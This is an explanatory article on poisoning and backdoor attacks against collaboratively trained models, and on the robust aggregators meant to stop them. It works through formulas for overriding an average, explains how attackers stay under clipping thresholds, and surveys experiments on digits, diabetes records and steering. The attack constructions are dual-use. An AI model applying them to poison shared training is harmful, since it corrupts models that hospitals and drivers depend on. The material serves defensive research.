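# Robustness to poisoning versus learning benefit in collaborative machine learning

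## Collaborative training, poisoning and robust aggregators

In collaborative machine learning, several participants, such as hospitals, phones, cars or companies, train one model together without sharing their data. A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. Participants exchange updates, which are either gradients (lists that give, for each parameter, how fast the loss changes as that parameter changes) or the parameters of a copy of the model that the participant has trained locally. This set-up is usually chosen for privacy, and Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict of Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, list medical diagnosis, autonomous driving, advertising and credit-risk prediction among the fields where it is attractive.

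Only the sender of an update sees the data behind it, so a participant can try to damage or steer the joint model by sending numbers that no honest training would produce, or by training on data it has falsified. This is called poisoning. Researchers have responded with robust aggregators, which are rules for combining updates that limit or remove the influence of malicious ones. The literature often calls a participant that may send anything "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing that covers both malicious participants and broken machines. Raynal and Troncoso suggest that these defenses, as a class, protect only participants who have little need of collaboration.

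### One training round

All participants start from the same public parameters. The group then repeats a cycle of three steps until some stopping condition holds.

1. Local training. Each participant computes the loss of the current model on its own examples and works out an update that would lower it.
2. Communication. Each participant sends its update to a server, or to its neighbors in a network.
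3. Aggregation. Whoever receives the updates combines them, in the simplest case by averaging, and changes the model accordingly.

In federated learning a central server does the aggregating. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, write the round as a single equation. At round t the server sends the parameter vector xₜ to all n participants, participant i returns a gradient Vᵢ, and the server computes

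xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

where γₜ is the size of the step and F is the aggregation rule. Plain averaging is the case F = (V₁ + … + Vₙ)/n. The minus sign is there because a gradient points toward higher loss. Everyone receives the same new model, and one party, which Blanchard and colleagues assume to be reliable, decides what to do with a suspicious update.

Decentralized learning has no server. In each round described in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022), participant i takes a gradient step on its own data, swaps the resulting parameters with its neighbors, and replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and theirs, xᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ, where the weights Wᵢⱼ add up to 1. Each participant runs its own aggregation, so models can differ from one participant to the next, and an attacker can send a different message to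 each neighbor. He and colleagues measure an attacker's power by the weight of its connections to honest participants, so one attacker with heavy links to everybody can do more harm than many attackers with light ones.

### Why averaging fails

Suppose five participants train a model with one parameter. Four are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 1.0. The fifth wants the overall average to be −10, so it sends five times its target minus the sum of the honest values, which is 5 × (−10) − 4.0 = −54. The five values then average −50/5 = −10. For a result of −1,000, it would send −5,004. Averaging doesn't limit how far one participant can move the result, and in a model with millions of parameters the attacker can repeat the calculation for each one.

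Blanchard and colleagues prove the general statement in one line. Suppose the aggregation rule is any weighted sum λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ with non-zero weights, and let U be any vector the attacker would like to see. If participant n sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

the output is U. More honest participants do not help, since an attacker among a thousand only has to multiply by a thousand instead of five. A weight of zero for the attacker would help, but the server would first have to know who the attacker is.

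The trick assumes that the attacker sees the other updates before sending its own. A fixed schedule can prevent that, but it offers little protection because the attacker can estimate those updates. In the example, an attacker who guesses that the honest values sum to 3.8, when they sum to 4.0, sends −53.8 and gets −9.96. Raynal and Troncoso, who use the same construction in their experiments under the name "state-override attack", note that the attacker can approximate the other updates with those from earlier rounds, with limited effect on the outcome.

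Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that a few malicious participants can significantly reduce performance even if they send only moderate values, which are hard to spot.

### What the attacker is after

Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model worse on inputs in general. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output only on inputs that the attacker has chosen. The best-known example is a backdoor, which makes the model give the answer the attacker wants when an input contains a particular feature and behave normally otherwise.

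Targeted attacks can be much harder to detect than untargeted ones. If an attack makes a diagnostic model fail on every patient with a condition that makes up 1% of cases, the model's overall accuracy drops by at most one percentage point. An honest participant could easily see a drop of that size between rounds without any attack. An untargeted attack that reduces accuracy from 95% to 60% is much easier to notice.

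Papers also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Raynal and Troncoso assume the attacker knows at least the public training settings, such as the model's architecture and learning rate, and the updates it receives. Blanchard et al. and Yin et al. assume that attackers have complete knowledge of the system and can work together. These assumptions are pessimistic, but a defense that works under them does not depend on the attacker's ignorance. Raynal and Troncoso exclude malicious federated servers because participants who accept whatever the server sends have no defense against it.

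### Score, reference, threshold

A robust aggregator needs a way to measure how suspicious an update is. Ideally, it would compute the worst error the model could make on any possible input after incorporating the update. Raynal and Troncoso observe that no participant can do this, since the set of possible inputs may be infinite and each participant knows only part of it. Actual aggregators use substitutes for this measure, most of which have the same components.

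The score R(θ) compares an update θ with a reference θ∗, which represents a good update, and is higher the worse θ looks. Designers can fix the reference before training, for instance as an update of all zeros, or have it recomputed every round. A recomputed reference can come from the evaluating participant's own data or from the whole group's updates, which are a sensible guide only if most of the group is honest. The threshold δ is the largest deviation from the reference that the aggregator accepts. If R(θ) is above δ, the aggregator either discards the update or shrinks it until it fits. Some aggregators instead rank the updates and keep a set number of the best.

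According to Raynal and Troncoso, a score must separate benign updates from malicious ones, and a participant with limited data must be able to compute it correctly.

### The standard rules

For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values that the participants sent. The related geometric median works on whole updates and returns the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.

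The trimmed mean, which Yin and colleagues analyze alongside the coordinate-wise median, also treats each parameter separately. It drops a fraction β of the values from each end and averages the rest. Since the attackers' values may all fall at the same end, β must be at least the attackers' share of the group.

Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, which selects one participant's whole update. Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates nearest to it, where n is the number of participants and f is the maximum number of attackers the designer expects, and returns the update with the lowest score. Its guarantee requires n > 2f + 2. Krum uses only the nearest updates because, if the sum included all of them, one attacker could submit a distant update that shifts the overall average away from the honest updates, and a second attacker could submit exactly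 that average and be selected. Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages the m updates with the lowest scores. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

Clipping keeps every update but shortens those that stray too far. In the centered clipping of Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, the server measures each update's difference from a reference v, scales down any difference longer than δ to length δ, and adds the average of the results to v. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) gives the formula, here with δ for the clipping length:

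v ← v + (1/n) Σⱼ (θⱼ − v) · min(1, δ/‖θⱼ − v‖)

The server starts with v set to the previous round's result and may repeat the step several times. In ClippedGossip, the decentralized version by He and colleagues, each participant uses its own parameters as the reference. He and colleagues called the method self-centered clipping in an earlier draft, and Raynal and Troncoso use that name.

The table compares the rules using the earlier example of five participants, where the honest average is 1.0. In one column the fifth participant sends −54, as above, and in the other it sends 0.7, a value an honest participant could plausibly have sent.

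| Rule | Result if the fifth sends −54 | Result if the fifth sends 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −10 | 0.94 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Centered clipping, v = 0.8, δ = 0.5, one step | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Using two neighbors, Krum gives each of the two updates at 1.0 a score of 0.01 and the update at −54 a score of about 6,039. Clipping reduces the attacker's difference from the reference from −54.8 to −0.5, so the attacker can move the result by at most 0.5/5 = 0.1 in either direction. If the attacker sends 0.7 instead, nothing is clipped and that value counts in full. Karimireddy and colleagues show that small shifts like this, hidden within the normal scatter of honest updates, can add up over many rounds.

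### When honest participants disagree

The toy example makes the rules look better than they are, because its honest participants nearly agree. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which an odd number of honest participants each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, even with no attacker.

Honest updates can differ for two reasons, and He and colleagues keep them apart. One is sampling noise. A participant usually computes its gradient on a random batch of examples, and σ² bounds the average squared distance between that gradient and the one for its whole data distribution. The other is heterogeneity: the participants' data distributions are themselves different. Writing fᵢ for participant i's expected loss on its own distribution and f for the average of these over the honest participants, He and colleagues bound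 heterogeneity by a number ζ²:

average over honest i of ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ²

Larger batches reduce the noise but not the heterogeneity. A children's clinic and a geriatric ward will send different updates however many patients each has, because they treat different people. Data are called IID (independent and identically distributed) when all participants draw their examples independently from one common distribution, in which case ζ² can be zero. Heterogeneous data are called "non-IID". Much of the early theory, including the guarantees of Blanchard and colleagues and of Yin and colleagues, covers the IID case.

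This complicates robust aggregation because a participant's unusual data may be the most useful to the others, but is also likely to put that participant's updates far from everyone else's.

### Judging by distance and judging by behavior

Raynal and Troncoso sort most existing aggregators into two classes. A distance-based aggregator judges an update by how far its numbers lie from the reference:

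R(θ) = Δ(θ, θ∗)

where Δ is a distance in the mathematical sense, usually the ordinary straight-line distance between vectors. Self-centered clipping is a clean example, with the participant's own update as θ∗. So is RoFL, a federated scheme in which participants prove cryptographically that their updates are not too long; the reference there is the all-zero update. Krum fits less neatly. Its score is a sum of distances to several neighbors, and Raynal and Troncoso bring it under the definition by positing a single reference point at the matching distance. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean are looser fits again, since neither gives an update a score as a whole.

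A behavior-based aggregator looks at what the model does once it has taken in the update:

R(θ) = π(θ; D) − π(θ∗; D)

Here D is the whole population of inputs the model has to serve, and π is some measure of performance on it, such as the loss or the error rate. In the RD-SVM scheme, a participant rejects a received model if it has a higher loss than the participant's current model. The ERR scheme compares the joint model's error rate with and without each update and discards the f updates that raise it most.

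The two classes require different information. Anyone with a reference can compute a distance, but the behavior score depends on D, which no participant has. A participant must therefore use its own sample S and compute R(θ, S) in place of R(θ, D).

Whether that works depends on how representative S is. A sample is ε-representative of D if, for every model under consideration, the loss on the sample is within ε of the loss over the population. With ε = 0.05, a model with a loss of 0.20 on the sample has a true loss between 0.15 and 0.25. If π is the loss, the behavior score subtracts one such measurement from another, so it can be off by up to 0.10. A sample can be unrepresentative because it is small or because it covers only part of the population. For example, a million handwritten zeros provide very little information about how well a model classifies sevens.

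### Two games

Raynal and Troncoso compare the ability to check updates with the ability to learn using games between a player and a challenger, which cryptographers use to define security. A player's "advantage" measures how well it does and by convention runs from 0 (no better than blind guessing, or no chance of success) to 1 (certain success).

The robustness indistinguishability (R-IND) game tests whether a participant P with local data S_P can tell a benign update from a malicious one.

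1. The challenger flips a coin, b = 0 or b = 1.
2. It obtains a benign update θ₀ from one source and a malicious update θ₁ from another.
3. It hands P the update θ_b. P may use its data S_P and whatever side information the setting allows, such as the other updates of that round.
4. P answers with a guess b′, and wins if b′ = b.

The honest participant is the player in this game, and the attacker is part of the source of malicious updates. That source can follow any strategy, so a result about the game does not depend on a particular attack.

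But the game needs a definition of "malicious", and the definition can change what a result means. In their analysis of behavior-based aggregators, Raynal and Troncoso call an update malicious if its true score R(θ, D) exceeds δ, and benign otherwise. R-IND then tests whether P can estimate the score from its own data, not whether the score is a good measure of harm. A backdoor that leaves the average loss almost unchanged could therefore count as benign.

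The other game, L-EUF (for learning existential unforgeability), tests whether P can do without the others. The player must "forge" a model nearly as good as the best one possible. Let L(m) be the expected loss of a model m over the population D, and let L∗ be the lowest value that any model of the chosen type can reach. P receives only its data S_P and a tolerance ε. It trains a model m and wins if

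L(m) < L∗ + ε

A small ε makes the game hard.

### Learning potential

P can play L-EUF with its own data, or it can play with the data of all n participants pooled together. Raynal and Troncoso call the difference between the two its learning potential:

learning potential of P = Adv(ε; S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ, D) − Adv(ε; S_P, D)

where Adv is the advantage in L-EUF. Pooled data represent the best that collaboration could possibly deliver, with nothing lost through noise or aggregation, so an actual training run may well bring a participant less than its learning potential suggests. The definition also applies to a federated server that holds some data. If such a server has almost no learning potential, the participants could skip the exchange and let it train the model alone.

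Suppose a large hospital and a small clinic want a model to read scans. The hospital has many thousands of scans covering ten conditions, and the clinic has two hundred covering two of them. In this invented example, the best possible loss is 0.10. A model trained on both collections reaches 0.11, one trained on the hospital's scans alone reaches 0.13, and one trained on the clinic's alone reaches 0.40. With a tolerance of ε = 0.05, a model succeeds if its loss is below 0.15. The pooled model and the hospital's own model both succeed, so the hospital's learning potential is 1 − 1 = 0. The clinic's own model fails, so the clinic's learning potential is 1 − 0 = 1.

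These values depend heavily on ε. With a tighter tolerance of 0.02, the loss threshold drops to 0.12 and the hospital also fails on its own, so its learning potential jumps from 0 to 1 although nobody's data have changed. With a looser tolerance of 0.35, both institutions meet the threshold alone and neither gains from collaborating. "Data-rich" therefore means having enough data to meet a given standard of quality, and a hospital that wants to remove the last two hundredths of loss still has a reason to collaborate. In their experiments, Raynal and Troncoso use a smoother measure, the difference in accuracy between a model trained on everyone's data and one trained only on the participant's own.

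Suppose the same two institutions play R-IND with a behavior-based score and a threshold of δ = 0.05. A malicious update makes the model misread one of the eight conditions that the clinic has never seen. The loss on the clinic's scans does not change, so the score is 0 and the clinic, which is the participant that needed the others, accepts the update. The loss on the hospital's scans rises by, say, 0.09, which is above the threshold, so the hospital rejects it.

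Raynal and Troncoso argue that this applies beyond the example, because a participant who can reliably recognize malicious updates already knows enough to train a good model alone and so gains little from the others. In the published version, *On the Conflict Between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025), they conclude that anyone who wants to learn from collaboration must accept some risk of harmful manipulation, whether the aggregator judges updates by distance or by behavior.

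## Filtering updates by distance

A distance-based aggregator takes little compute and needs no test data because it never runs the model that an update would produce. But Raynal and Troncoso argue that distance measures the size of a change but not its harm, so an attacker can do damage with updates of ordinary size.

### How three aggregators fit the form

Raynal and Troncoso test three aggregators that obtain their references in different ways. RoFL's reference is all zeros, so the distance is the update's length. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) designed *RoFL* for servers that receive only encrypted updates and therefore cannot measure their length. Each participant attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing about the update except that its length is within δ. If the proof fails, the server discards the update. Honest participants shorten any update longer than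 δ before sending it.

Self-centered clipping rejects nothing. After clipping, everything that enters a participant's average lies within δ of its own update, whoever sent it.

MultiKrum fits the form Δ(θ, θ∗) < δ less well. Raynal and Troncoso posit a reference point whose distance from an update equals that update's score. Such a point exists for any single update, but a filter of this form needs one reference for all the updates it compares, and the posited point can change from one update to the next because each has its own nearest neighbors. Raynal and Troncoso assert that the score fits the form but do not prove that a common reference exists.

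In the earlier example (updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −54, with f = 1), the scores are not distances from a common reference. With unsquared distances, which Raynal and Troncoso use, an update at 1.0 scores 0.1 and the update at −54 scores 109.9. These scores differ by 109.8, but the distances from two updates to a common reference can differ by at most the distance between the updates, which is 55 here. Averaging the neighbor distances instead of adding them does not produce a common reference either. The updates at 0.9 and 1.1 would then both score 0.1, so the reference would have to be 1.0, but an update at 1.0 would score 0.05 instead of 0. The original score of Blanchard and colleagues adds squared distances, which takes it further from the definition.

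MultiKrum also has no fixed δ. It keeps a set number of updates, so its effective threshold depends on which updates arrive in that round. It still selects updates only by their position, so the practical objection to filtering by distance applies to it too. However, a theorem about filters with a single reference does not automatically cover it.

### From perfect filtering to learning alone

For a distance-based filter to be both safe and useful, Raynal and Troncoso require that every update within δ of the reference be benign and every update beyond δ be malicious. Otherwise the filter either lets poison in or throws useful contributions away. A participant P that meets this requirement wins the R-IND game with an advantage of exactly 1. Theorem V.1 connects that to the L-EUF game, in which P has to train a good model alone:

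if Adv(R-IND) = 1 for some threshold δ∗, then Adv(L-EUF; ε) = 1 for every tolerance ε

A participant with a perfect filter could therefore match the best possible model without help, and its learning potential is zero. Raynal and Troncoso sketch the proof as follows.

1. P has chosen the distance Δ, the reference θ∗ and the threshold δ so well that it separates benign from malicious updates without error.
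2. To choose them that well, P must know what distinguishes updates that help with the task from updates that hurt. P can use this knowledge as a test for helpful updates.
3. P searches among the updates within δ of θ∗ and keeps those that pass the test.
4. From these P builds a model with the lowest loss that any model of its type can reach. That wins L-EUF at ε = 0, and so at every larger ε.

Equivalently, the theorem implies that no participant with something to learn from the others can have a perfect filter. This result is limited because, as Raynal and Troncoso acknowledge, the theorem does not apply when the advantage is below 1. A participant that misjudges one update in a thousand is already below 1, and the theorem does not establish how much that participant could gain from collaboration or how much harm the misjudged update could do. It is therefore compatible with guarantees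 that limit the damage from undetected updates. For advantages below 1, Raynal and Troncoso rely on accumulation over many rounds and on experiments.

The second step of the sketch treats "harmless" and "helpful" as the same thing. RoFL always accepts the all-zero update, which is harmless, but a participant that applied only all-zero updates would never learn. If "benign" instead means "an honest participant could have sent this", applying benign updates in sequence might imitate an honest training run. But an honest run ends at the model the group's limited data support, which need not be the best possible.

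The two games also give P access to different information. In R-IND, P may look at the other participants' updates, on which MultiKrum depends entirely, but in L-EUF it has only its own data. A server that spots outliers by comparing updates from a mostly honest group cannot do this when it trains alone. The inference from filtering to learning is more convincing when P computes the reference from its own data, as in self-centered clipping.

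The search in the third step does not account for the computation required, and Raynal and Troncoso call it inefficient. For a model with a million parameters and only two candidate values for each, the number of possible updates has more than 300,000 digits. Recognizing a solution can be much easier than finding one. For example, anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, but finding them may take impractically long. A participant that could recognize good updates but not find them would still have a reason to collaborate, because the others would find them. In practice a participant would follow gradients instead of searching blindly, but gradients come from data, and the sketch does not include an estimate of how much data checking needs compared with training.

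### Small shifts add up

Training takes many rounds, and an attacker can stay below the threshold in all of them. Over τ rounds, the shifts can add up to as much as δ × τ. If the attacker's target model is at a distance of 30 from the current one, reaching it takes at least 6 rounds with δ = 5, 30 with δ = 1 and 60 with δ = 0.5. If training is too short for that, the attacker can choose a closer target. Raynal and Troncoso compare the defense to gradient descent in which someone controls the size of the steps but not their direction.

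The threshold also limits honest participants. If δ is small enough to clip their updates, halving it roughly doubles the number of rounds they need to cover the same distance. Raynal and Troncoso conclude that no value of δ is inherently good, because δ sets both the speed of learning and the speed of manipulation.

The product δ × τ is an upper bound, and attackers will often fall well short of it. When 20 participants clip and average with equal weights, two attackers can shift the result by at most 2δ/20 = 0.1δ per round, or 5δ over 50 rounds instead of 50δ. Honest updates in later rounds may also undo part of each shift, which would reduce the accumulated total.

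*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) shows that the effects of small malicious updates can accumulate despite centered clipping. In this defense, participants send momentum, a running average of their gradients, instead of their latest gradient. Averaging over time reduces the scatter of honest updates, which makes malicious ones harder to hide. The server clips updates that are too far from the previous round's combined momentum. But attackers can also know or estimate this reference, and the paper presents an attack that stays close enough to it to escape clipping while pushing the model off course round after round. In simulated image classification, the attack lowered the test accuracy of centered clipping and other robust aggregators by up to 33%. The attackers in these simulations knew every participant's data, which is the best case for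 them.

Özfatura and colleagues also propose a new defense, which in their simulations withstands this attack and earlier ones on both IID and non-IID data. Raynal and Troncoso describe the defense as random changes to the reference and say that it gives a false sense of security, because by Theorem V.1 any filter that still permits learning can be evaded by some attacker. They report no experiments against it. The theorem implies at most that such a filter will sometimes be wrong, and experiments are needed to determine how much an attacker could achieve through those errors.

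### The experiments on handwritten digits

Raynal and Troncoso tested all three aggregators on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Eighteen honest and two malicious participants trained a small three-layer network for 50 epochs, exchanging updates once per epoch. The attackers tried to replace the honest participants' model with one whose parameters are all zero, which gives the same answer for every image. RoFL and self-centered clipping used δ = 1, and MultiKrum kept slightly more than half of the updates. Raynal and Troncoso tracked accuracy and the distance between the honest participants' models and the attackers' target.

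With non-IID data, accuracy did not rise under any of the three aggregators, and the models moved toward the target, with the distance approaching zero under MultiKrum. With IID data, the honest participants learned, and their models drifted toward the target more slowly. Based on this trend, Raynal and Troncoso expect that the attack would eventually have succeeded there too, but 50 epochs were not enough to show it.

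They also conclude that these aggregators prevent all learning when the data is non-IID. But the attack was running during the test, so the attackers, the aggregators or both could have caused the flat accuracy. He and colleagues trained on the same digits without attackers. Half of the participants held only the digits 0 to 4, and the other half only 5 to 9. Their clipping method did about as well as plain averaging, so clipping can allow learning from very different data, at least when nobody is attacking.

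Raynal and Troncoso repeated the MNIST training with self-centered clipping at three values of the threshold δ to isolate its effect. They measured honest learning in runs without attackers and manipulation in runs with them.

| δ | Accuracy without attackers | Models under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No improvement in 50 epochs | Move very slowly toward the target |
| 1 | Improves, but stays below its best level | Move closer, without reaching the target |
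| 5 | Improves quickly | Reach the target almost exactly just before epoch 50 |

Both speeds rise with δ, as the argument predicts. Raynal and Troncoso describe them as proportional to δ, but three settings are hardly enough to establish that. They also say that at δ = 1 the attackers had enough influence to control a few parameters and insert a backdoor. They did not test a backdoor, and results from RoFL suggest that whether one would succeed depends on which inputs it targets.

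### Can anyone choose a good threshold?

He and colleagues found much less sensitivity to the clipping threshold. On MNIST, with ten honest participants and two attackers, they tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 10 against three attacks and obtained similar accuracy throughout. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024), by contrast, describes the threshold as a very sensitive parameter and notes that He and colleagues' theoretical rule for setting it requires knowing which participants are honest.

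Part of the disagreement may arise because the effect of a clipping length depends on how much honest models differ. A length of 1 is strict if they typically differ by 10 but does not constrain them if they differ by 0.1. The size of these differences depends on the network, the optimizer and the amount of training between exchanges. He and colleagues used gradient descent with momentum, while Raynal and Troncoso used Adam, an optimizer that scales the step for each parameter separately. The attacks also differed, since only Raynal and Troncoso used one built to overwrite the whole model, but this cannot explain why their honest participants learned nothing at δ = 0.5 when there were no attackers.

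Participants could instead recompute δ in every round from the updates they receive. Raynal and Troncoso tested this with self-centered clipping, setting each participant's δ to the root-mean-square distance between its own update and everyone else's. Attackers can inflate δ by pushing the participants' updates further apart, and in the experiment they almost tripled its average. Raynal and Troncoso infer that the subsequent attack would run three times as fast.

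The adaptive rule that He and colleagues recommend computes the clipping length from only the closest neighbors. It leaves out the most distant ones, up to the largest share of the weight that attackers might hold. Suppose a participant has four equally weighted neighbors, three at a distance of 1 and an attacker at a distance of 10. If the participant's own distance of zero counts as a fifth value, the rule that Raynal and Troncoso attacked gives a clipping length of √(103/5) ≈ 4.5. Leaving out the most distant neighbor gives √(3/5) ≈ 0.8. The near-tripling is therefore evidence against thresholds that count every neighbor, but not against He and colleagues' rule. However, their rule requires someone to estimate in advance how much weight the attackers could have.

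Lycklama and colleagues also recompute the threshold in each round, as 1.5 times the median length of the participants' updates. Attackers can't move the median very far unless they make up about half of the group. The threshold also shrinks as training progresses and honest updates get shorter, whereas a fixed one would let attackers send updates that are increasingly long compared with honest ones.

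### Common and rare inputs

The experiments of Lycklama and colleagues directly test the claim that no δ is good. The researchers trained one model on handwritten digits, with 30 of 3,383 participants taking part in each round, and another on small color photographs, with 40 of 100 taking part. The data were non-IID in both. Attackers tried to insert backdoors, such as classifying sevens as ones or green cars as birds.

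A single attacker could insert the backdoor in a single round when there was no limit on the length of updates. A suitable limit stopped the attack, even when one attacker took part in every round and adapted to the limit. For digits, a limit of 1.0 stopped it with almost no loss of accuracy, while 0.1 slowed learning unnecessarily and 10 was too loose. For photographs, a limit of 5.0 worked. The median-based threshold also stopped these attacks without slowing training. So some δ allowed learning and blocked a persistent attacker, at least when attackers were few. For digits, the backdoor had almost no success when attackers made up at most 6.6% of a round's participants, but it worked on more than half of the targeted images when they made up 26.7%.

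The results changed when the attackers targeted two rare kinds of input, European-style sevens and planes in one airline's livery. One attacker who took part in every round slowly taught the model the wrong answer despite the median-based limit. The backdoor's success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds for digits and 500 for photographs, while the rate for common inputs stayed below 10% throughout. Attackers could also make common inputs behave like rare ones by adding a small pattern of pixels.

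Lycklama and colleagues attribute the difference to honest participants' data. Nearly all participants have ordinary sevens, so honest updates quickly correct a model that misreads those digits, but very few have the rare images, so errors on them go uncorrected. The attacker's small shifts accumulate as Raynal and Troncoso describe, but only where few participants have the data to correct them. These are also the cases in which participants most need each other. If only one hospital treats a rare disease, it teaches the model about that disease through the same kind of small, repeated and uncorrected shifts, so a limit strict enough to stop the attacker would also stop the hospital.

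Lycklama and colleagues still consider length limits worthwhile, because an attacker must take part in many rounds to exploit rare inputs. They estimate that if a system picks participants at random from a huge pool, the attacker would need to control more than 1% of all devices, or hundreds of thousands in the largest deployments. A network of ten hospitals that all take part in every round does not have this protection.

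### Diabetes and steering

In two further experiments with small groups of this kind, Raynal and Troncoso rebuilt published applications and attacked them. The attackers again tried to drive all of the model's parameters to zero.

One application predicts diabetes from medical records. Ten participants, two of them malicious, each held between 39 and 80 patient records, with the data split IID. When Raynal and Troncoso looked at the individual predictions, they found that the final models under all three aggregators answered "no diabetes" for every patient and so missed every case. The error rate settled at 32% because that was the share of test patients who had the disease. This equals the best result of the original work by Grama and colleagues, so judging by the error rate alone, one would have concluded that the defenses worked.

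The experiment is a good argument for looking beyond a single average score, but it is weaker as a measurement of the attack. The original result is no better than that of a model that always answers "no", so it is unclear how many cases an honestly trained model would have detected. Raynal and Troncoso also compare their error rate with the published one instead of with a run of their own set-up without attackers. However, identical answers for everyone are what a model with all parameters at zero would produce.

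The other application predicts a car's steering angle from a photograph of the road ahead. Eleven vehicles, one of them malicious, shared the data evenly. The root-mean-square error stalled at about 0.25 under all three aggregators, compared with 0.107 in the original work by Nguyen and colleagues. With MultiKrum and RoFL, the final model predicted an angle of zero for every photograph. With self-centered clipping, the honest vehicles' models predicted only positive angles, much smaller than the correct ones. Cars relying on these models would turn too little or not at all.

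However, Raynal and Troncoso trained for 300 epochs and the original work for 3,000, so some of the gap between 0.25 and 0.107 may come from the shorter training. Predictions of exactly zero for every road are evidence of the attack, since they match its target. The small positive angles under self-centered clipping are harder to attribute, because a model that has not finished training can also predict small angles. A 300-epoch run without the malicious vehicle would separate the two effects, but Raynal and Troncoso compare their result with the published figure instead.

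## Filtering updates by testing them on local data

A behavior-based aggregator tests the model that an update would produce, so it can catch small but harmful changes that a distance filter would let through. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (2025) gives an example from radio monitoring, in which attackers targeted one of 16 channels. Early in training, a filter that compared the updates' parameters missed the attackers. Once learning had stabilized, the central server could filter out the malicious models by testing them, because they were less accurate on the targeted channel.

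That server had test data for the channel under attack. A participant that relies on its own data may have none for the inputs an attacker chooses. Raynal and Troncoso's second theorem concerns this problem.

### How RD-SVM and ERR decide

RD-SVM is a decentralized scheme for training support vector machines, a type of classifier that in its basic form separates two classes with a flat boundary. It measures performance by the hinge loss. For an example with the label y, which is +1 or −1, and a model output s, the hinge loss is

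max(0, 1 − y·s)

For a positive example, an output of 2 gives a loss of 0. An output of 0.4 has the right sign but gives a loss of 0.6 because it is too close to the boundary, and an output of −1 gives a loss of 2.

In each round, a participant goes through three steps.

1. It computes the average hinge loss of its current model on its own data.
2. It computes the same average for each model it has received.
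3. It rejects every model with a higher loss than its current one.

The current model is thus the reference θ∗, and the threshold δ is zero. If the current model has a loss of 0.30, the participant accepts a neighbor's model with a loss of 0.28 and rejects one with a loss of 0.31. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* that RD-SVM uses all of a participant's examples in every round, which suits small linear models better than deep networks.

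*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) introduced error-rate-based rejection (ERR), designed for a server that holds a small validation set of labeled examples set aside for testing. The server combines updates with another aggregation rule, such as the median, and judges each update by how leaving it out affects the result.

1. It aggregates all the updates into a model A.
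2. It aggregates all of them except the one under test into a model B.
3. It subtracts B's error rate on the validation data from A's. If A misreads 12% of the examples and B misreads 10%, the update's score is +2 percentage points.
4. After scoring every update, it removes the f updates with the highest scores and aggregates the rest.

As in Krum, f is the expected maximum number of attackers, and the server removes that many updates in every round, even when nobody is attacking. Fang and colleagues also propose a version that compares losses instead of error rates.

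### Theorem VI.1

Raynal and Troncoso state Theorem VI.1 for behavior-based aggregators in general. An update is again "malicious" if its true score is above δ. The theorem relates two games: in R-IND, a participant tells malicious updates from benign ones, and in L-EUF, it trains a model alone. A participant's advantage in L-EUF is proportional to its advantage in R-IND, so a participant who can check updates accurately would have little to learn from the others.

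In the proof sketch, if participant P's sample S is ε-representative of the population D, then the losses P measures are off by at most ε and its scores by at most 2ε. P therefore correctly judges every update whose true score is more than 2ε from the threshold.

P can also train on S. Let m be the model with the lowest loss on S, and let m∗ be the model with the lowest loss over the population. With L_S for the loss on the sample and L for the true loss,

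L(m) ≤ L_S(m) + ε ≤ L_S(m∗) + ε ≤ L(m∗) + 2ε

The first and last steps hold because S is ε-representative, and the middle one holds because no model has a lower loss on S than m. So the model that P trains alone comes within 2ε of the best possible one.

With ε = 0.02 and a best possible loss of 0.10, P's scores are off by at most 0.04 and its own model has a loss of at most 0.14. P can therefore check updates accurately, but if a loss of 0.14 is good enough for its purposes, it has no learning potential and gains nothing from them.

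For the converse, Raynal and Troncoso consider a participant P who would learn a lot from another participant's data Sᵢ. Sᵢ must then include some part of the population that a model trained on P's own data S does not handle well. If S does not represent that part, P's test results are also unreliable there, and P cannot tell malicious updates from benign ones. P's checks on the inputs Sᵢ covers therefore get worse as the amount P could learn from Sᵢ increases.

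The proof sketch supports a weaker claim than the theorem. Raynal and Troncoso show that testing and learning both improve as S becomes more representative, but they do not derive a constant ratio between the two advantages, which "proportional" would require. The bound on P's own model also assumes that training finds the model with the lowest loss on S, which neural network training may not do.

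The converse is most convincing when S contains no examples of some kind of input. S can also be inadequate just because it is small. A sample too small for training may still be large enough for testing, and the theorem would then overstate how much data testing requires.

### A missing class

Suppose a participant has images of only the digits 0 to 4 but needs a model for all ten digits, which are equally common. Its current model learned the other five digits in earlier rounds and misclassifies 10% of the images of each digit. The participant now receives two models, one honest and one malicious, and applies RD-SVM's rule with error rates in place of hinge losses.

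| Model | Errors on 0–4 | Errors on 5–9 | Errors overall | Score on local data | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
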